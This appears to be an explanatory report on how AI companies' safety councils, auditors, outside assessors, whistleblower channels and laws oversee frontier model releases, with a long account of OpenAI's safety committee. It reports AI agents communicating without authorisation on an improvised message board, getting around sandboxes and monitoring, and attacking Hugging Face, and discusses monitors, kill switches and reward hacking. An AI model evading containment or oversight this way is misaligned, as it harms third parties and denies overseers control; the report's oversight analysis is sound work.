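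A fixed term of perhaps five years would also help, with no renewal and no move to a product job for a year or two afterwards. The company would lose an experienced officer at the end of each term, but it could keep the deputies. The committee should also review the officer's record, since two years without a delay or halt could be a sign of capture.

The annual outside review that Anthropic commissions would probably miss a captured officer, because it covers only procedure, and a captured officer can follow every procedure. To detect capture, the reviewers would have to sample the cases the officer closed, read the original evidence and decide whether they would have closed them too.

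## Audits, outside assessors, protected reporting and the law

A council can meet on time, keep good minutes and still approve the wrong things, and an officer who has lost their independence can certify complete files for years. Somebody therefore has to check what the council and the officer decided and what they knew at the time. Internal auditors can do this, outside assessors can test the models and safeguards independently, and employees can report problems that neither group thought to look for.

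| Check | What it examines | Who pays | Who sees the result | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The files of the council and the officer, and whether controls work | The company, from a budget the directors approve | A board committee and management | Managers agree to a repair and a date, and the auditors check again |
| Outside assessment | Models, safeguards and the evidence for the company's claims | The company, or the assessor's own donors | The company, then usually the public, often with redactions | Publicity; the company decides what to change |
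| Protected report | A particular danger or breach | The company, for its own channel | The people the employee tells | An investigation, and perhaps a lawsuit if the company retaliates |

### Internal audit

Internal auditors evaluate whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and work in practice. They usually report to the board through its audit committee. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that AI companies should adopt this practice instead of inventing their own. He expected auditors to find safeguards that do not work and to give directors a more accurate idea of the risk. He also suggested that they serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

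An auditor reviewing the coding agent's approval could first compare the limit of 50 engineers with the access logs. The auditor might then check whether the critic finished the dissent report before the council voted, and ask the officer why the register still listed a filter as working seven months after its last test.

Auditors can't reread every case, so they take samples. Suppose the officer closed 200 cases last year, ten of them wrongly. A random sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 50 has a 95% chance. If the auditor recognises a bad decision only half the time, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 50 falls to about 74%. An accountant may notice that a test report is missing but not that the test was too easy, so the audit team needs people who understand machine learning.

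Internal auditors cannot stop a release. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, a head of audit who considers a risk unacceptable must take the matter to the board if managers accept that risk. A charter can go further and require the council to reopen an approval if an audit shows that the evidence for it was incomplete.

Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the ability of individual auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not; it proposed such a rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Large listed companies generally have internal auditors anyway, though mostly to check financial controls.

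### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is two pages long and describes four layers:

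1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
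4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. Its most useful feature is that the auditors report to directors, so their findings cannot go only to the chief executive. Of the companies that signed, OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees. The safety frameworks that Google, Meta and xAI published in 2025 mentioned no such committee, so those companies may have to set one up or give the work to an existing committee.

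The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Until then, a company that never hired an auditor would be embarrassed but not penalized.

The accord also leaves companies to settle details such as who counts as independent, how much the auditor may see and how much the public may read, which determine whether an audit is any good. It gives none of the four layers the power to stop a release. A board committee could satisfy the wording by having a problem fixed after launch, when the model may already have harmed someone. A charter that implements the accord should therefore specify which findings block a launch until the company has fixed them.

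### Outside assessors and who pays them

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Such tests can show how a model responds to a request for help with a weapon, but they reveal little about how the company's engineers use the model or what its safety council read before approving it.

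The company often controls what is published about the results as well. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post.

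An assessor can still publish an unwelcome finding. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. It objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and considered it weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

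METR can publish such a finding but cannot make a company act on it. The charter can address this by requiring that every adverse outside finding go to the council, which would have to answer in writing by a fixed date and decide whether its approval still stands.

METR does not accept payment for this work, although companies have given it access to their models and the tokens to run them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. This removes the concern about fees, but METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes a review can invite someone else next time.

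The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some plants were instead randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

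The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays. But it suggests that a good auditor can give bad information if the company can replace them. AI companies still choose their own evaluators. If all the developers paid into a fund, and the people who ran it also assigned the assessors, that would come closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to Google DeepMind staff. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026. It argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information.

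### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix the problems they find before publication. Such a delay is reasonable when a report would tell attackers about an open security hole, but it needs a fixed limit. Otherwise, the company can postpone publication by making repairs slowly.

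OpenAI announced agreements with its first four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
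| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a wider study of monitoring still needs an agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

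These assessors will see much more than an evaluator who works through an external interface. Depending on the task, OpenAI will give them unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Apollo will test four claims separately, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and will list the questions it could not assess. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Transluce both plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

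Critics objected mainly to the limits on whom assessors may talk to. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots.

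Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told the assessors that somebody had switched off a monitor over a weekend, and the logs no longer existed, Apollo could report this only with OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it some control over whether employees' damaging accounts are published.

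Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complained that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticised appear in the assessors' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

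Goodfire's independence is also in question. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may well improve OpenAI's models, but a firm that works mainly for the developer's own researchers is a weak substitute for an auditor.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her description is accurate, and limited access is reasonable at the start of a pilot, but assessors still have much less access than employees do, and Altman promised them the same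 access.

In any case, having four months on site will help Apollo's team. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi pointed out. This is the biggest omission for anyone interested in the council. An assessor may discover that a test is poor without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group knew this when it recommended a release. Transluce's follow-up comes closest to checking this, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results inform its release decisions.

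### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators first and has given one of them, METR, broader access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

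Most other evaluators will get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, which so far only METR uses, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

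SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the first tier. Readers told that "independent evaluators" reviewed a report therefore need to know which tier those evaluators were in.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also expects them to be financially independent of that company. OpenAI also has protocols for conflicts of interest, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and a process for resolving disputes.

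METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

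The public therefore learned what METR thought but could not check most of its reasons. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have disagreed. Anthropic's fear of helping its rivals is a legitimate reason to limit what is published, but not what the people who supervise Anthropic can see. An assessor should be able to send the full report directly to the board committee and, in Anthropic's case, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If management delivers it instead, the directors have to trust that they received all of it.

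GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. It says assessors should cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. A six-week pilot can produce a good report on those weeks, but the report won't cover tools that the company connects to its agents after the assessors leave.

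### Protected reporting

Some problems leave no written record for an auditor or assessor to read. An engineer may know that a colleague reran a test until the model passed, or that a manager discouraged questions about a result. Whether the board finds out depends on how many people know and how willing they are to report it.

Suppose 20 employees know about a problem and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If the company restricts the information to five people, the chance falls to 23%. If good protection doubles each person's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance that at least one of the 20 reports rises to 88%. The real figures would differ because employees influence one another, and a single dismissal could make all 20 keep quiet.

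Contracts can discourage employees from reporting concerns. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

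California's frontier AI law, SB 53, made part of this compulsory in 2026. A large frontier developer must give employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director the report accuses. The law bans retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

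This protection is strong but covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a salesperson or contractor who learns of a danger may not qualify. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include outside assessors, so an engineer who confides in an embedded METR researcher would need to rely on some other law.

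OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the dismissals ostensibly concerned improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. The public facts do not show whether OpenAI was justified. Even if it was, its other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. A charter could address this by listing embedded assessors among the people staff may talk to about safety concerns without permission.

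The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

### Laws that shape a charter

Most AI laws affect councils indirectly, by requiring companies to publish how they manage risk and to report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

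| Measure | Date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect safety staff who report dangers |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Hire an independent auditor to check compliance, and publish a summary |
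| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Published July 2025; voluntary | Assign responsibility for systemic risk; use independent evaluators in most cases; report incidents within 2 to 15 days; inform staff about whistleblower protection |
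| California SB 813, original text | Introduced 2025 | Let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices |
| California AB 1405, original text | Introduced 2025 | Register AI auditors with the state and set rules for their conduct |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what governance practices ensure that this happens. They must then follow the framework. If it describes a safety council that does not actually operate, the company could therefore be in breach of the law, even though the law does not require a council.

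#### Audits

Illinois goes furthest on audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors. A compliance audit could examine whether a company follows its own rules, which OpenAI's embedded assessors will not do. The audit's value will depend on whether the auditor can read the council's minutes and the evidence files, so the charter should grant that access.

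As first written, California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a state-approved private body a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. That would have given companies a good reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 included a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Bills often change, so anyone drafting a charter should check the current text and status of both.

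#### Incident deadlines

The deadlines differ enough to affect how a charter handles emergencies. Suppose the company discovers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that its coding agent has broken into another firm's computers, and the event is reportable everywhere. New York's 72 hours end at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. The European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so that report is due on Thursday. California allows 15 days, which end on a Sunday two weeks later. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, however, California requires the company to tell an authority within 24 hours.

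The New York report could be due before the council votes on whether to ratify the officer's halt, so a charter should authorise the officer and the general counsel to notify regulators without waiting for the council.

California law might not require a report. SB 53 defines most critical safety incidents by death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also counts a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent steals data from one company and injures nobody, the incident could fall outside the definition. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, but a company's council should still set a lower threshold for its own reports than the statute does.

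#### Responsibility under the European code

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal blueprint for a council and an officer. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership belongs to executives who run the business activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product.
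- Support and monitoring belong to at least one executive who does not run those activities.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

The code also calls for each role to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An AI Safety Officer fits the support and monitoring role if the officer does not also run research or product development. Anthropic signed the code in 2025. If its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is still the Responsible Scaling Officer and also manages research, the company would need another executive for the monitoring role. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the AI Act where it applies to them.

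#### Penalties and the power to stop a release

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while a $1 million fine would be 0.005% of sales. A $1 million fine would hardly affect that company's decision to launch, although the publicity and the obligation to disclose might.

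Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that SB 53 does not provide. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed it from the final law. In the United States, a company's own council may therefore be the only body with a clear procedure for refusing a release on safety grounds.

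Other proposals include the federal FRONTIER Act, a draft federal bill from Anthropic and a California proposal from State Senator Josh Becker. Because these are only proposals, a charter should not present them as binding. The charter can require the general counsel to tell the council if one becomes law.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

Companies have little reason to fear a bad review when assessors have no power and the law imposes only small fines. The American nuclear industry gave its companies a reason by having operators judge one another. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The presidential commission on the accident had urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs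 to INPO and helps fund it.

About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Some of its members are engineers and operators on loan from other companies. They read files and watch people work, and they know from experience which shortcuts a tired crew is likely to take. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive.

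INPO does not publish the grades, which makes managers more willing to be frank with the team. But it shares them with the chief executives of other operators, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. Each company also has its own reason to care about the others' safety, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

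INPO can also take its criticism beyond a company's management. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, a severe assessment that blamed the company's corporate culture. Within months the company's president and chief executive both left.

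Peach Bottom is evidence for both peer pressure and regulation, since the managers left only after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO also did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Experienced colleagues can share blind spots, and an industry's own reviewers may be slow to embarrass a member.

AI companies would find the arrangement harder to copy. American electric utilities mostly had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. A reviewer on loan from a rival AI company could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, but letting a competitor watch a training run is harder than sharing a standard. A team of independent assessors and former employees could make the visits instead. The team could send its grades to the directors of every member company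 and to their insurers, who can act on the grades without knowing the technical secrets.

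## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in practice

There is more public evidence about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than about any other council that can stop the release of an AI model. Two state attorneys general wrote its powers into agreements with the company, and its chair has testified about it in court. Outsiders still know much more about the committee's powers than about its actions.

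### From the 2023 dismissal to an independent committee

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had full legal authority over OpenAI, but he returned as CEO within days because its employees sided with him. The directors' only public explanation was that he was not "consistently candid" with them. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the dispute drew wider attention to the worry that OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

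A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, since directors may lose trust in an executive over what he tells them without objecting to any particular product. If Toner was right, the board's main problem was inaccurate information, and a safety committee would face the same problem.

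In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

Altman was one of four directors on the committee. The others were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had helped dismiss Altman and kept his seat. The other five members were technical and policy leaders at OpenAI, including its chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company. They knew its models well, but they were reviewing processes they ran, and five of them worked under Altman.

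The committee's review led OpenAI to restructure the committee itself. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent board committee with no executives on it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command who had joined in June.

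Company leaders would brief the new committee on safety evaluations before major releases and report to it on monitoring afterwards. It would also approve the company's safety framework. It could, "along with the full board", delay a release until its concerns were resolved. That wording leaves open whether the committee could delay a release alone. The board had defined the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

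### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee's powers became a matter of public law because OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure. A nonprofit had controlled the business since its creation, and OpenAI initially proposed ending that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, objected. In the final plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation and received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

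OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced matching commitments the next day.

The most unusual commitment requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against a public purpose, but on these issues OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". If a month's delay for safety reasons would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales, its directors have to leave that loss out of the decision.

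The rule is hard to apply because a director who wants to release a model can argue that delay would give the lead to a less careful rival, or leave OpenAI unable to pay for safety research, and that either outcome would hurt humanity. These arguments are about the mission and are sometimes good, but they support the same decision that shareholders would want. A court would find it very difficult to tell whether the director had acted for the mission or for the shareholders, unless the minutes recorded a discussion of revenue.

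The agreements also keep the committee within the nonprofit and require a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This matters because those thresholds cover only a few extreme dangers. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee is also concerned with chatbots' effects on people's mental health, which no capability threshold covers.

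Kolter may not sit on the corporation's board, but he may attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He also receives whatever safety information the directors get, so the company can't share such information with them and keep it from him. This doesn't help if managers withhold the information from the directors too.

Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also allowed someone outside the company to object if those powers shrank. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The safety councils at other AI companies have nothing comparable.

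Critics cautiously welcomed the deal. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, called it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, who later helped write the group's reports, said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, but might otherwise have little to do with what actually happened.

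### From the Safety Advisory Group to the committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and management accepts or rejects them. The Safety and Security Committee then "provides oversight" of management's decisions.

OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025, six months before the agreements, so it describes a weaker committee than the one that now exists. A body with an approval right must agree to a decision before it takes effect, while a body that oversees decisions can examine them afterwards. Kolter has referred to the committee's "final review" of models, which suggests that in practice it sees them before release.

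The framework also affects which dangers reach the committee in an organised form. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. That harm must be severe, impossible to produce with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Three areas qualified in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

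A model's ability to work for long periods without direction, or to undermine its own safeguards, did not qualify. OpenAI listed these as research categories, for which its measurements and rules were less developed. Yet in the framework's cybersecurity table, OpenAI warned that a model skilled at hacking and able to act alone for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring, making every other risk harder to track. OpenAI's agents did get around these controls fifteen months later.

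OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Most of the text it was rewriting in August 2026 dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety*, which collects the company's posts, shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November, so the April 2025 text was probably still in force when California sued in November.

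In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53, which allows fines when a developer breaks its own framework. According to Not For Private Gain, which compared the two documents, the newer one omits the duty to stop developing a model at the Critical level and doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. If that reading is right, OpenAI has put its council's main duties in the document that is harder to enforce.

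### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer on 12 May 2026, when he testified at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought over its conversion into a more conventional company.

He testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay. Many other times, he said, a model had also been held up because the committee asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

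This record is the best evidence that the committee does something, and OpenAI's directors built it up in less than 20 months after the committee became independent. The delays caused by requests for data suggest that members read what they receive and notice gaps, since a council that existed only for show would have little reason to ask for more.

The testimony leaves out nearly everything needed to judge how well the committee did. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. In July 2025, for example, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years so that staff could run more safety tests. The committee may have asked for that delay, or management may have decided on it alone.

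The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because managers may respect the committee or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. Kolter did not describe a dispute over an expensive launch, which would be more informative.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day Kolter testified, a group of OpenAI's agents had just begun communicating in a way nobody had authorised. The table lists the main warnings and decisions from that day until OpenAI told the public.

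| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from one another start using an improvised message board | A team notices during May but does not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation | They advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | Staff patch the server, which also wipes the message board |
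| 7 July | Repairs are complete | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI has not yet connected it with its own tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | Staff move to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The Safety and Security Committee will oversee the investigation |

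Agents used the message board for 53 days before the crash. The attack came two weeks after the advice not to stop the evaluation. Not For Private Gain considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and reports that one employee said related incidents had "been happening for a while". The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, since a large research company sees odd behaviour from its software every day. But by 7 July OpenAI had a suspicious evaluation, unauthorised communication and a crashed server, and the team still returned to the same kind of test.

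Someone at OpenAI made each of those decisions, but outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the message board, the advice of 27 June or the restart, or whether it knew of earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI's reporting failed if nobody told the committee, and the committee's judgement failed if it knew and let the tests continue.

It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped an evaluation. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", which should include testing. But its explicit power to halt applies to releases, and these agents were not part of a release. The answer depends on the contract that defines the approval right, and OpenAI has not published it.

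The committee could at least have asked which activities had no monitoring. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. The company had concentrated them on training runs and internal deployments. The off-site board at Davis-Besse made a comparable mistake when it noted the clogged air coolers but never asked what the acid was doing to the reactor lid.

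It was reasonable to have the committee oversee the investigation of most of the questions, since it is further from the research teams than any manager. But if the investigators need to establish what the directors knew and when, an outside lawyer should handle that part, because the committee would be overseeing an inquiry into itself.

#### The pauses

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each project and let it resume once it was safe. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

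The company also changed the burden of proof. In June, the responders had asked whether they needed to stop. Under the new monitoring system, an alert about a probable breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Part-time directors cannot take part in a decision that must be made within half an hour, but they can approve the rule for it beforehand and check later whether staff followed it, for instance by reading the record of every alert that did not lead to a pause. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee does this.

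OpenAI halted work on its most capable models again in September, and David Robinson, who had led its work on safety transparency, resigned that autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his complaint that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge. One of his examples was a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

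### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

During the investigation, OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), within a day of concluding that the model might meet that threshold. It began a limited release of Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating.

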